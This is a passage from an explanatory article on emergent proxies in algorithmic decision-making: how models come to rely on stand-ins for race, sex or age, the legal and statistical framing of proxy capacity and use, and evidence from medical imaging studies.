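# Emergent proxies in algorithmic decision-making: why they are hard to predict and can appear late

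## What is a proxy, and what makes one emergent?

An algorithm can sort people by race, sex or age without any record of these traits, because other facts about a person often carry the same information. Lawyers and computer scientists call such a fact a proxy. Some proxies have been familiar for decades, and people have sometimes chosen them on purpose. An emergent proxy is one that nobody put into the system or foresaw.

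*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes an imaginary bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will have trouble repaying. The bank uses a computer to look for patterns in twenty years of records on earlier borrowers. The records include addresses but not skin colour or ethnic origin. The computer finds that borrowers from postcode F-67075 often defaulted, so the bank begins to refuse applicants from there. If the postcode correlates with ethnic origin, the bank is now turning away people of one origin more than others, although nobody at the bank decided to do so.

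In this case, the target (Y in formulas) is default, the outcome the bank wants to predict. The postcode is a feature, one of the input variables. During training, the computer searches past cases for relations between the features and the target. The resulting set of relations is the model, and its prediction for a new applicant is Ŷ. Ethnicity is a protected attribute (A), meaning that law or morality restricts treating people differently because of it. The bank kept ethnicity out of the inputs, a policy called blindness, or fairness through unawareness.

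Blindness to the protected attribute did not help the bank's applicants, and few people defend it as a complete remedy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls it ineffective because the remaining features also encode the protected attribute. In *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026) make a milder claim about insurance, that leaving protected attributes out of a pricing model does not guarantee prices free of discrimination.

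What happened at the bank might be direct or indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on the ground of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination is a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The American terms, disparate treatment and disparate impact, correspond roughly. A postcode rule that wasn't meant to disadvantage anyone looks like indirect discrimination, and *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), an article on European law, classifies most accidental discrimination by proxy this way. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that the classification matters because a company can defend an indirectly discriminatory practice by showing a proportionate justification, whereas EU law allows almost no defence of a directly discriminatory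 one.

### Two meanings of one word

"Proxy" also commonly means a measurable substitute for what an organisation wants to predict, which is often not recorded anywhere. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both come up in discussions of biased algorithms. For example, a hospital may want to find its sickest patients, but illness is harder to measure than spending, so it builds a model that predicts spending as a proxy for illness. If one group gets less care than another for the same condition, its members will look healthier in the data than they are, and the model will fail to identify its sickest members.

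In Stanford Law School's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data*, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko objects that risk models usually measure something other than what they are meant to measure. Researchers call the resulting error label bias. We call what is measured instead a "substitute target" and use "proxy" only for a stand-in for a protected attribute.

The hospital chose the wrong outcome, Y, to predict, and it could correct the error by predicting something closer to illness. The bank's problem is in its features. Even if its records of default, the outcome it cares about, are perfectly accurate, the postcode still carries information about ethnicity into the decision. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* treats the two as separate kinds of flaw in a data set. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), an early attempt to define the bank's problem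 formally, also separates them, since its definition does not require the target to be difficult to observe. A single system can have both flaws.

The term "proxy" is also used for a tool that helps check a model for unfairness. Such a check requires knowing who belongs to which group, and that data is often missing. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) shows how to train a stand-in for the missing attribute. The paper recommends this only where nobody can collect the real attribute, and warns that someone who wanted to discriminate could use the same stand-in. These stand-ins are proxies for A in the full sense, but they are not emergent because they are built deliberately.

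### Capacity and use

Suppose the bank's critics establish that most residents of postcode F-67075 belong to one ethnic group. They have shown that the postcode could reveal ethnicity, but not yet that the model uses it. Weerts and colleagues distinguish these two claims with a pair of terms from earlier work by Tschantz.

Proxy capacity is the extent to which the protected attribute A can be reconstructed from a variable P, which may be one feature or several together. It is usually measured statistically, for example by correlation. If nine in ten residents of F-67075 belong to a group that makes up one in ten of the population elsewhere, the postcode has high proxy capacity. It would have none if the group's share were the same in every postcode. Some researchers require more than a correlation. Kilbertus and colleagues count P as a proxy only if A is among its causes, as it would be if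 landlords' prejudice steered people of one ethnicity into F-67075. A variable that merely shares a cause with ethnicity would fail this test despite having statistical capacity. Which correlated variables should count as proxies is disputed, partly on moral grounds.

Proxy use is the extent to which P induces the predictions Ŷ. In a simple model such as a linear regression, which is a weighted sum of features, the weight on the postcode shows how much the postcode affects the prediction. More complicated models have no such weight, so an investigator changes P and observes how the prediction changes.

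Even in a simple regression, the weights and a causal analysis can give different answers about whether the model uses a proxy. Weerts and colleagues imagine a regression that ranks applicants for a software job, with a heavy weight on years of programming experience and almost none on degree subject. Judging by the weights, degree subject hardly matters. But people who study software engineering start programming as students, so an applicant with a different degree would also have had different experience, and therefore a different score. The causal definition of Kilbertus and colleagues includes everything that a change in the proxy P affects, so under that definition the model could still discriminate by gender through degree subject.

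Discrimination by proxy needs both capacity and use. Capacity without use is common. Weerts and colleagues give the example of face photographs, which have proxy capacity for race because modern machine learning could almost certainly predict skin colour from them. But a system built on these photographs does not necessarily treat people differently by race. A model that detects whether somebody is wearing glasses might give the same answers if skin colour were invisible. Use without capacity is not discrimination by proxy either. For example, a lender may rely heavily on income in a town where all groups earn alike.

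*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) measures how strongly a proxy is associated with the protected information (ε) and how much it influences the output (δ), each on a scale from 0 to 1. A postcode that revealed every applicant's ethnicity but never affected a decision would have ε = 1 and δ = 0. The paper also looks for proxies in the intermediate computations, the quantities that a program works out on the way from inputs to answer. Two inputs that are not proxies themselves can combine to form one at this stage, which a list of input variables would not show.

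### How a proxy can be emergent

F-67075 is a good example of a proxy, but not of an emergent one. The imaginary bank didn't intend its rule, but somebody should have foreseen it. American lenders and other businesses once refused service to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there, a practice called redlining, so anyone who now puts an address into a credit model should expect it to reflect who lives there. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports that institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables" when they review their models, and a postcode is an obvious candidate for such a list.

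This makes "emergent" a slightly awkward word, because whether a proxy is emergent depends on what people knew and did as well as on the variable. A proxy that surprises one bank may already be known to another. Even so, there are three fairly distinct ways competent people can miss a proxy, and they differ in whether its capacity or its use changes.

#### By combination

In a hypothetical pool of 400 loan applicants, half belong to an ethnic minority, and the applicants are spread evenly over two postcodes and two occupations. In the northern postcode, all the drivers belong to the minority and all the cooks to the majority. In the southern postcode, it is the other way round. Each postcode and each occupation is therefore half minority and half majority. A reviewer who checks the features one at a time will find that neither has any proxy capacity and will pass them both. Together, the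 two features identify every applicant's ethnicity. They form a perfect proxy, a combination so informative that adding ethnicity to the inputs would change no prediction.

The numbers are invented, and in real data it is more common for many features to be weakly associated with group membership and for those associations to add up. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* gives the example of browsing history, which can reveal gender even though a visit to any one website may reveal little. Weerts and colleagues are particularly worried about this case because the people who build a model may not know about a link to a protected attribute that exists only in the combination of features.

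A combination can also be deliberate. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the American retail chain Target reportedly used purchases of about 25 products to work out which customers were pregnant. Each product alone may have revealed little. The resulting score was complicated but not emergent, because Target's statisticians set out to detect pregnancy. If a model for setting credit limits had arrived at the same 25 products without anyone looking for pregnancy, the proxy would have been both complicated and emergent.

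#### During training

Training a large model involves many small adjustments to its internal numbers, and engineers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. If the training records stay the same throughout, the proxy capacity of the input features is constant, so postcode and occupation together reveal as much about ethnicity at the start of training as at the end. But the model's use of that information can change. Its predictions might depend on income alone at an early checkpoint, and on whether an applicant is a driver with a northern postcode at a later one. An auditor who tested only the early checkpoint would correctly report that it did not use the proxy.

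Capacity can also change in one respect. Training shapes the model's intermediate computations, so a quantity inside the model that had little to do with ethnicity at first may come to track it closely. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* describes the biases of such models as hard to detect because they rest on subtle correlations that training algorithms discover. That remark is not about timing, but it shows why timing matters, since no person selects the correlation and there is therefore no moment of decision that a reviewer could go back and inspect.

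#### After deployment

A bank may use the same model unchanged for years while its borrowers change. Researchers use the term "drift" for a change in the population, or in the relations among variables, after a model is built. Suppose postcode F-67075 was ethnically mixed when the bank collected its data, and rising rents elsewhere later pushed one group into it. The formula still attaches the same penalty to the postcode, so its proxy use, meaning how far the output depends on the postcode, has not changed. But the postcode's capacity to indicate ethnicity has gone from nothing to a great deal, and the same refusals now fall mostly on one group. If the bank retrains the model on newer records, use may shift too.

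*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* describes the opposite danger for its deliberately built proxies. They work only while the data resemble the data used to build them, and this may stop being true after training without the user noticing. A test on the day of training would miss both this later loss of a link and the later formation of a new one.

A proxy that forms late is different from one that people find late. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that some effects of design choices may become apparent only when a system is running in the real world. Those effects include proxies that were active from the start, which somebody could have found before launch with enough care. By contrast, no test of the original data would have found the link between ethnicity and F-67075 before the group moved in, though a forecast of who was likely to move there might have given some warning.

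### Who uses which words

The literature has no settled term for emergent proxies. The closest wording is in the title of a poster, "'Emerging proxies' in information-rich machine learning", from the symposium on ethics in engineering, science and technology (IEEE, 2023). "Information-rich" suggests proxies formed by combining variables, since a model with more variables has more to combine.

Other writers use different terms. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* adopts a distinction between "simple" proxies, which are single features, and "complex" ones, which are sets of features. Barocas and Selbst, as summarised by Zuiderveen Borgesius, use "redundant encodings" for cases in which membership of a protected group happens to be recorded in other data. Both sets of terms describe where the information is found, without specifying whether anyone meant to use it.

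Lawyers tend to start from intention instead. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* contrasts accidental discrimination by proxy with "masking", in which a company picks a proxy to hide what it is doing, and says the accidental kind is probably more common. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) describe "unintentional" proxy discrimination and the "less intuitive proxies" that an AI system will find when its makers remove the obvious ones. "Less intuitive" is close in meaning to "unforeseen", but it doesn't indicate when the proxy appears. Mann and Matzner's term "emergent discrimination" refers to a broader legal problem than emergent proxies. The law review article *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* finds "myriad definitions" of a racial proxy among courts, scholars, governments and companies.

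These labels can combine in different ways. Target's pregnancy score was complex and intentional. A single postcode variable that becomes a proxy over time is simple, unintentional and late.

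## How does an algorithm find a proxy for something it was never told?

An ordinary training procedure adjusts a model until its predictions come as close as possible to the outcomes in past records, using whatever features are available. No part of this procedure searches for ethnicity. But if ethnicity would have helped predict those outcomes, any feature that carries information about ethnicity will probably help too, and the adjustments will tend to give it weight.

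Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to a protected group (A = 1) and half do not (A = 0). In the protected group, 20% default on their loans, compared with 10% of the others. The lender leaves A out of the data but records another feature, P, such as whether the applicant lives in the east of the city. P equals A for 80% of people in each group. For simplicity, assume that P is related to default only through A, so within each group, people with P = 1 and people with P = 0 default at the same rate.

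### What training rewards

Training requires a measure of error, commonly squared error, which is the difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), squared and averaged over many cases. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the standard result that this error is lowest when the prediction is E[Y | X], the average outcome among people with the same features X. The chapter compares this to a lookup table that lists how often people with each combination of features default.

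If the lender has only P, the table has two rows. Among applicants with P = 1, 80% have A = 1 and 20% have A = 0, so their default rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. Among applicants with P = 0, the proportions are reversed and the rate is 12%. The lender can work out both rates from P and the repayment records without knowing that A exists.

The same reasoning applies to any set of features whose only connection with default is through A:

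E[Y | X] = 10% + 10% × Pr(A = 1 | X)

The left side is the prediction that minimises error, and the right side is the probability that the applicant belongs to the group, rescaled. In this population, a model can get better at predicting default only by getting better at guessing A. Real features are usually related to the target in other ways too, so the guess about A is only one part of the prediction. It still reduces error as long as A carries information about the target that the other parts lack.

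### The omitted variable in a regression

Economists know this effect as omitted-variable bias. Suppose the outcome follows the equation

Y = α + βA + ε

where α is a constant, β is the difference that A makes, and ε is everything else that affects the outcome and has no correlation with P. An analyst who may not use A fits a regression of Y on P alone. The slope of a regression with one feature is Cov(Y, P) / Var(P), the covariance of the outcome and the feature divided by the variance of the feature. Putting the equation for Y into this formula gives

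slope = Cov(α + βA + ε, P) / Var(P) = β · Cov(A, P) / Var(P)

because neither the constant nor ε has any covariance with P. So P inherits part of β although it has no effect of its own. In the lender's case β is 10 percentage points, Cov(A, P) is 0.15 and Var(P) is 0.25. The slope is therefore 6 points, which is the difference between 18% and 12%.

If P also has an effect γ of its own, the slope becomes γ + β · Cov(A, P) / Var(P). The analyst sees only this total. Someone with data on A can separate the two parts by adding A to the regression and measuring how much P's slope changes.

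Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, use this test to decide what a feature is a proxy for. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model included people's genetic predisposition, so it is a proxy for genes. It would probably still predict claims if the model included race, so by their definition the insurer is not discriminating by proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mostly on African Americans.

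A similar-looking check is much less informative. Some developers include A in a trial model along with every other feature, find that it is not statistically significant, and conclude that the model is fair. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a paper about a child-welfare classifier, calls this a misconception, because the result shows only that A adds little once the model accounts for the other variables. The same result would be expected if those variables were already acting as proxies for A.

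### How weak signals add up

One feature that matches A for 80% of people is a strong proxy. The lender may also have two others that are equally accurate, perhaps the applicant's phone network and the type of shop where they buy food. Suppose all three are independent given A, meaning that within either group, knowing one does not help to guess the others. When all three equal 1, the odds that the applicant has A = 1 are 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, or 64 to 1. The best prediction is then 19.85%, almost what the lender would predict if it knew A. When all three equal 0, the best prediction is 10.15%.

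| Features available | Best predictions of default | Average gap between the groups' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% for everyone | 0 points |
| One | 18% or 12% | 3.6 points |
| Two | 19.4%, 15% or 10.6% | 5.3 points |
| Three | 19.85%, 18%, 12% or 10.15% | 6.6 points |
| A itself | 20% or 10% | 10 points |

The values in the last column are lower than one might expect from the extreme predictions because the features often disagree. All three agree for only 52% of applicants, and the rest get a prediction of 18% or 12%. The column also measures how much guessing A improves the predictions. Three features give 66% of the reduction in squared error that A itself would give, and one feature gives 36%.

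Much weaker features can do the same if there are enough of them. A feature that matches A for 60% of people is poor evidence, since a coin would match 50%. But the majority of 20 such features, again independent given A, identifies A correctly about 81% of the time, and the majority of 100 does so about 98% of the time. The expected lead of correct answers over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of features, from 4 (12 against 8) to 20 (60 against 40). Random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of the number of features, from a standard deviation of about 4.4 to about 9.8, so it is much less likely to erase the lead with 100 features than with 20.

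The browsing histories mentioned earlier consist of such features. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States when the chapter was written.

These figures depend heavily on the features being independent. If all 100 were copies of one another, they would identify A 60% of the time, the same as a single feature. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of features within each group, 100 features are equivalent to roughly nine independent ones, which would identify A about 73% of the time. Adding more features of the same kind would never bring the total above the equivalent of ten.

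Real features tend to overlap in this way, since people's incomes, addresses, jobs and shopping are all related. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) point out that the textbook argument assumes independence, and that few people had tested its conclusion on large administrative data sets. They tested it on American health records. Once a model had patients' names and addresses, over 1,000 further features, including diagnoses, allergies and insurance plans, added little information about race. A larger data set is therefore not automatically a much better proxy. Health records might still reveal a lot about race by themselves, because this result covers only what they add to names and addresses, which already reveal a good deal.

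Correlated features can also reveal more together than they do separately. In the earlier pool of 400 applicants, postcode and occupation revealed ethnicity only in combination, because the northern drivers and southern cooks all belonged to the minority. This worked because the two features were related differently in each ethnic group. Correlation usually makes features redundant if it is the same in every group, but if it differs between groups, the features together can identify people whom no single feature would.

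### How a model builds a combination without naming it

A plain linear regression could not use that signal. Suppose the minority applicants in the pool of 400 default at 20% and the majority at 10%. Northerners, southerners, drivers and cooks then each default at 15%. The regression gives each feature a weight of zero and predicts 15% for everyone, unless an analyst adds a variable for being both northern and a driver. More flexible models can form such a variable without an analyst adding it.

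A decision tree finds a proxy by splitting the past cases by one feature, then splitting each group by another. It predicts the average outcome in each final group. If it splits the 400 applicants by postcode and then by occupation, it ends with four groups. The default rate is 20% for northern drivers and southern cooks, and 10% for the other two groups. Each group contains people of only one ethnicity, although the tree has no variable for ethnicity, only paths such as "northern, then driver".

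This perfectly balanced case is hard for trees. Many tree-building procedures choose the split that reduces error most at each step, and here the first split doesn't reduce it at all. A procedure that stops when a split brings no improvement would stop immediately. Real data are rarely so even, and a slight imbalance lets the first split reduce error a little, after which the second can separate the groups. Methods that combine many varied trees have more chances to make a useful first split.

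Some evidence suggests that this flexibility matters outside invented examples. Cheng and colleagues compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with the usual formula for estimating race from names and addresses, which assumes that name and address are independent given race. The forest did better with the same information, and the researchers attribute the gain to its picking up non-linear relations and interactions between the inputs. However, they trained the forest to predict race, so the result shows how well a model can infer race from these inputs, not whether a model trained for another purpose would use them as a proxy for race.

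A neural network combines inputs in its hidden units, which are small calculations between the inputs and the output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and commonly passes on the result only if it is positive. If north is coded as 1 and south as 0, and driver as 1 and cook as 0, one hidden unit can calculate north + driver − 1, which is 1 for a northern driver and zero or less for everyone else. Another can calculate 1 − north − driver, which is positive only for a southern cook. The outputs of the two units add up to A for every applicant, so if the network predicts 10% plus 10 points for each unit that is switched on, every prediction matches the default rate of the applicant's ethnic group.

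Nobody has to choose these weights. Suppose the network begins by predicting 15% for everyone, which is on average 5 points too low for northern drivers and southern cooks and 5 points too high for the others. Training changes each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, and it can reduce this error only by treating the four combinations differently. With two hidden units, training may fail to reach the solution from some starting weights, but larger networks have many more ways to reach it. They also tend to spread the combination over many units, none of which an engineer would recognise as ethnicity.

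Some methods do not produce weights or splits. Johnson's philosophical paper *Algorithmic Bias* uses one of them, k-nearest neighbours, to show that a biased program need not contain a biased rule. The program finds the past cases whose features are closest to those of the new case (five of them, for example) and gives the new case the label that most of them have. If a loan program of this kind had no data on ethnicity, an applicant's nearest neighbours would be people with similar addresses, jobs and shopping habits. Many of them would share the applicant's ethnicity, and their repayment records would decide the case. An auditor could read the whole program and find no mention of ethnicity or of a stand-in for it.

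### Redundant encodings and perfect proxies

When the other features still contain information about A, computer scientists call this a redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes discrimination by redundant encoding as replacing an explicit test for membership of a group with one that is "in practice, essentially equivalent", and treats redlining as a well-known form. It also suggests that months or years of online activity may contain a person's group membership "holographically". Part of a browsing history can still reveal a person's sex, though less reliably than the full history, much as a fragment of a hologram can show the whole picture less clearly.

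Dwork and colleagues give the example of sexual orientation on Facebook. Deleting the fields for a user's sex and the sex they are interested in almost certainly does not hide their orientation, since an informal study had found that a man's orientation could be predicted from that of his male friends. Dwork and colleagues add that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about it or recognises it. They are describing an emergent proxy, although they do not use the term.

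Barocas and Selbst (2016) brought the idea into discussions of American discrimination law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. In a passage that Prince and Schwarcz quote, they observe that with enough variables, a system will determine how relevant group membership is to the trait it is predicting "whether or not that information is an input". This can happen even when every variable is relevant and none is suspicious. They also note that the criteria an employer has good reason to use may happen to sort people by group. In a set of slides, *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), Barocas says there is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be before it is worrying.

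Cheng and colleagues distinguish two senses in which researchers use "redundant encoding." In the first, the features predict A almost with certainty. In the second, a model trained without A is equivalent to one trained with it. The second can be true even when the first is false. For example, if default depended only on income, and income differed somewhat between ethnic groups, adding ethnicity to a model that already had income would gain nothing, even though income predicts ethnicity poorly.

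A perfect proxy, such as postcode and occupation in the pool of 400, is a redundant encoding in the second sense. The philosophers Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, use the term for tools that predict whether an offender will reoffend. For a model that predicts an average outcome, the condition that adding A changes no prediction can be written as

E[Y | X, A] = E[Y | X]

The lender's three features do not meet this condition. An applicant whose features are all 1 gets a prediction of 19.85%, but about 1 in 65 such applicants has A = 0, and learning this would lower the prediction to 10%. For the 48% of applicants whose features disagree, learning A would often change the prediction meaningfully. The condition for a perfect proxy is therefore strict, and a model can get much of A's predictive value from features that do not meet it.

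Davies and Douglas think machine-learning tools are more likely than older tools to find a perfect proxy for race. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, an older tool, uses 12 variables that people selected, including age, marital status and history of alcohol abuse. A machine-learning tool can draw on far more data. Davies and Douglas also ask whether using a perfect proxy for race is morally as bad as using race itself.

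Davies and Douglas show that an imperfect proxy can produce a larger gap between groups than a perfect one. In their example, members of a racial group are more often poor, which makes reoffending more likely, but also have stronger family and community ties, which make it less likely. Suppose poverty raises the group's reoffending rate by 8 points and the ties lower it by 5, so the true difference is 3 points. An older tool that measures poverty but not the ties would predict a difference of 8 points, while a tool with a perfect proxy for race would predict 3. If the older tool instead measured poverty badly, a perfect proxy would widen the gap.

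### What happens after somebody bans a proxy

If a model can use a proxy in place of A, the obvious response is to prohibit the proxy too. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), for example, prohibits employers and health insurers from using genetic test results, and also from using family medical history, participation in genetic research or visits to a genetic counsellor.

Prince and Schwarcz accept that banning obvious proxies may stop a person who picks a proxy on purpose. They argue that such bans do little to stop a model trained on large amounts of data, because it will switch to "slightly less intuitive or slightly less accurate" proxies. Without family history, a model might use membership of a social media page about genetics. New York and California have extended their legal definitions of race to cover hairstyles, and Prince and Schwarcz suggest that a model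 without data on hairstyles might use purchases of hair products or the Netflix shows a person watches. These examples are hypothetical, but the reasoning behind them follows from the arithmetic of the omitted variable.

In the lender's example, a linear regression on all three features gives each a weight of about 3.5 points. If a regulator bans one feature and the lender fits the regression again, the weights on the other two rise to about 4.4 points each. This happens without anyone instructing the regression to compensate. The model loses the banned feature's share of the information about A, and the weights on the other two make up for part of that loss, just as P's weight picked up part of β.

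After the ban, the best predictions for applicants whose two remaining features agree are still about 19.4% and 10.6%, compared with 19.85% and 10.15% before the ban for those whose three features agreed. The ban does reduce the average gap between the groups from 6.6 points to 5.3, but it achieves less when more features can replace the banned ones. With 100 independent features that each match A for 60% of people, banning half of them would lower the share of people whose group can be identified from the permitted features only from about 98% to about 92%.

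The result would be different if few other features carried the information. *Classification* notes that researchers in some studies choose a small number of features to be roughly independent of one another, so A may have no good redundant encoding. Prince and Schwarcz's argument applies best to models with hundreds or thousands of inputs, such as records of purchases, locations and online activity. In such data, the substitute may be a combination of many items whose connection with A is not intuitive, so a regulator who wanted to ban it next would struggle to identify it.

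How much a model gains from a substitute for A also depends on why A predicts the target. Prince and Schwarcz give the example of the gene for Huntington's disease, which almost always causes the illness. No other data predicts the illness as well, so a model that isn't allowed to use the gene will always gain from a stand-in for it, such as visits to a support group's website. They call proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" in such cases.

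In other cases, A predicts the target only because it is related to something else. Young women have fewer car accidents than young men partly because they drive more carefully, and insurers have found care hard to measure. A car insurer's model that is not allowed to use sex therefore predicts accidents better if it finds a proxy for sex. But devices that record sudden braking measure care more directly, and as insurers obtain such data, the proxy becomes less useful. Similarly, if a job requires tall people and the employer has no record of height, a model may use viewing habits as a proxy for sex, which roughly predicts height. If the employer recorded applicants' heights, the proxy would no longer help.

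Most real cases are mixed. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons, partly because of differences in measurable habits such as smoking, and perhaps partly because of social factors that are hard to measure. Adding smoking data to a life insurer's model would reduce the predictive value of a proxy for sex but not eliminate it.

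## What evidence is there that models find and use proxies?

With real data, it is easier to study whether features can act as a proxy (capacity) than whether a model relies on them as one (use). To study capacity, a researcher trains a model to predict the protected attribute from the other features and measures how well it does. To study use, the researcher needs a model built for another purpose and a way to change or remove the information it might rely on. Most of the published evidence therefore concerns capacity, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of use.

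### Race in medical images

Image-recognition networks can learn to tell a patient's race from an X-ray, though radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to do this using patients' self-reported race. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they still did well on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

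The team then looked for the cue. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density and age together with 0.61, and the patients' diagnoses with 0.61 at most. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, while models using the images exceeded 0.95. Capping the brightness of the pixels, which hides differences in bone density, made almost no difference to how well the images predicted race.

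The networks could still predict race after most kinds of damage to the images. They kept an AUC above 0.95 when the researchers shrank the images to 160 by 160 pixels, and they did better than chance even at 4 by 4. Added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. Another filter removed everything except fine texture. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that the radiologists on the team could not tell that the filtered images were X-rays, yet networks trained on these images still predicted race well. The researchers also cut each image into nine squares. Removing any one square barely changed performance, and any one of the top three squares was enough for an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88.

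Gichoya and colleagues did not identify the cue. Their results look like the case of many weak, overlapping signals, so there may be no single cue to find.

Later researchers have found some likely sources of the information about race in medical images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews work showing that a simple count of the grey levels in a chest X-ray can reveal race, and that technical settings such as the angle of view contribute a lot. *RadDiff* (2026), which compares sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words, attributes the prediction of race largely to non-biological confounders, meaning other circumstances that vary with race. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that most of the information in heart MRI scans came from outside the heart, in the fat under the skin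 and in image artefacts. Networks still predicted race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images.

The result was much weaker for ultrasound videos of the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from these videos but race much less so, and that the race predictions did not carry over well from one hospital to another. The paper concludes that its models predicted race through known confounders. Gichoya and colleagues had tested several confounders in X-rays and found them too weak to explain the predictions, even in combination, so the explanation may differ between types of image. The explanation matters a great deal under a causal definition of a proxy, like that of Kilbertus and colleagues, but not for statistical capacity, since a camera angle that varies with race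 reveals race as well as anatomy would.

Models can also infer race from medical data other than images. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), a model distinguished Black from White patients using only vital signs, with an AUC of 0.74. Among 1,064 patients matched exactly on age, the AUC was 0.78.

### Do diagnostic models use what the images reveal?

All the models described so far were built to predict race, but a hospital would use one that predicts disease. Banerjee and colleagues therefore trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one that they trained to predict race from the network's intermediate computations. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*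 that disease models in radiology, ophthalmology and dermatology also carried demographic information in their intermediate computations.

Banerjee and colleagues infer that such models are likely to use racial cues in their decisions, but their experiment does not establish this. The new last layer used the information because the researchers trained it to, and the original one may have ignored it. The result shows that the model has the capacity to use proxies for race, but not whether it uses them.

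Even the capacity to encode race may owe little to training on disease. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared disease models with a network trained on photographs of everyday objects. According to Sutariya and Petersen's review, the two encoded race to a similar degree. The network trained on photographs cannot have learned race as a shortcut to diagnosing pneumonia, so some of the information these tests recover is probably retained by any network that processes images.

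Sutariya and Petersen found much less information about race in their own disease model, with an AUC for race of about 0.64. They had used only frontal images, one per patient, and taken other precautions that earlier work had linked to lower bias. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) reports that probes, small models trained to read an attribute from another model's internal numbers, recovered sex from most chest X-ray models but missed race, although other methods flagged both. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers train and examine the model.

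Sutariya and Petersen also prepared the X-rays in different ways to see whether this would reduce the racial information in the model. These are their results on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data:

| Preparation of the images | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average difference in disease AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Contrast enhanced | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
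| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Cropping reduced both the racial information and the gap between groups. But masking removed the most racial information and left the largest gap, and the gap was smaller with enhanced contrast even though that removed no racial information. The differences between the gaps are small and may be noise. Still, if the original gap came mainly from the model's use of race, we would expect the gap to track the amount of racial information more closely.

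A more direct way to test whether a model uses the information is to erase that information and see whether the diagnoses change. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) did this with 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. A foundation model, a large model trained for general use, had turned each image into a list of numbers. The researchers removed the parts of these numbers that a linear model could use to predict age, race and sex, and then trained new diagnostic models on the rest. They measured how often each model classified sick patients as healthy.

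Before erasure, this error was more common among patients under 40 than in the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points with one foundation model and 13.6 with another. Erasure reduced these gaps to 5.4 and 10.1 points. This is evidence that the diagnoses had depended on demographic information, but Askari and Golnari erased all three attributes together, so they cannot tell how much of the reduction was due to age alone. The result for race is inconclusive. With the first model, the gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty was large enough to include no change. With the second, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6. A more flexible probe could still recover some racial information after erasure, so the diagnoses may still have depended on it.

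Before erasure, a linear model could predict sex from the second foundation model almost perfectly, yet the gap between men and women in missed disease was close to zero both before and after erasure. The foundation model therefore had nearly complete proxy capacity for sex but showed no sign of the disparity that people usually fear from it.

Erasing the signs of age might make a diagnostic model less accurate even if it had never used age as a shortcut. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc at the back of the eye, so the erasure might also remove signs of the disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) tests whether a loss of accuracy comes from a shortcut or from shared signs by pairing each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age. Within such pairs, age and sex barely help to predict who is sick. If erasing them still lowers accuracy, the disease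 and the demographic traits must share visible signs. If the loss disappears, the model had been using age or sex to guess the diagnosis.

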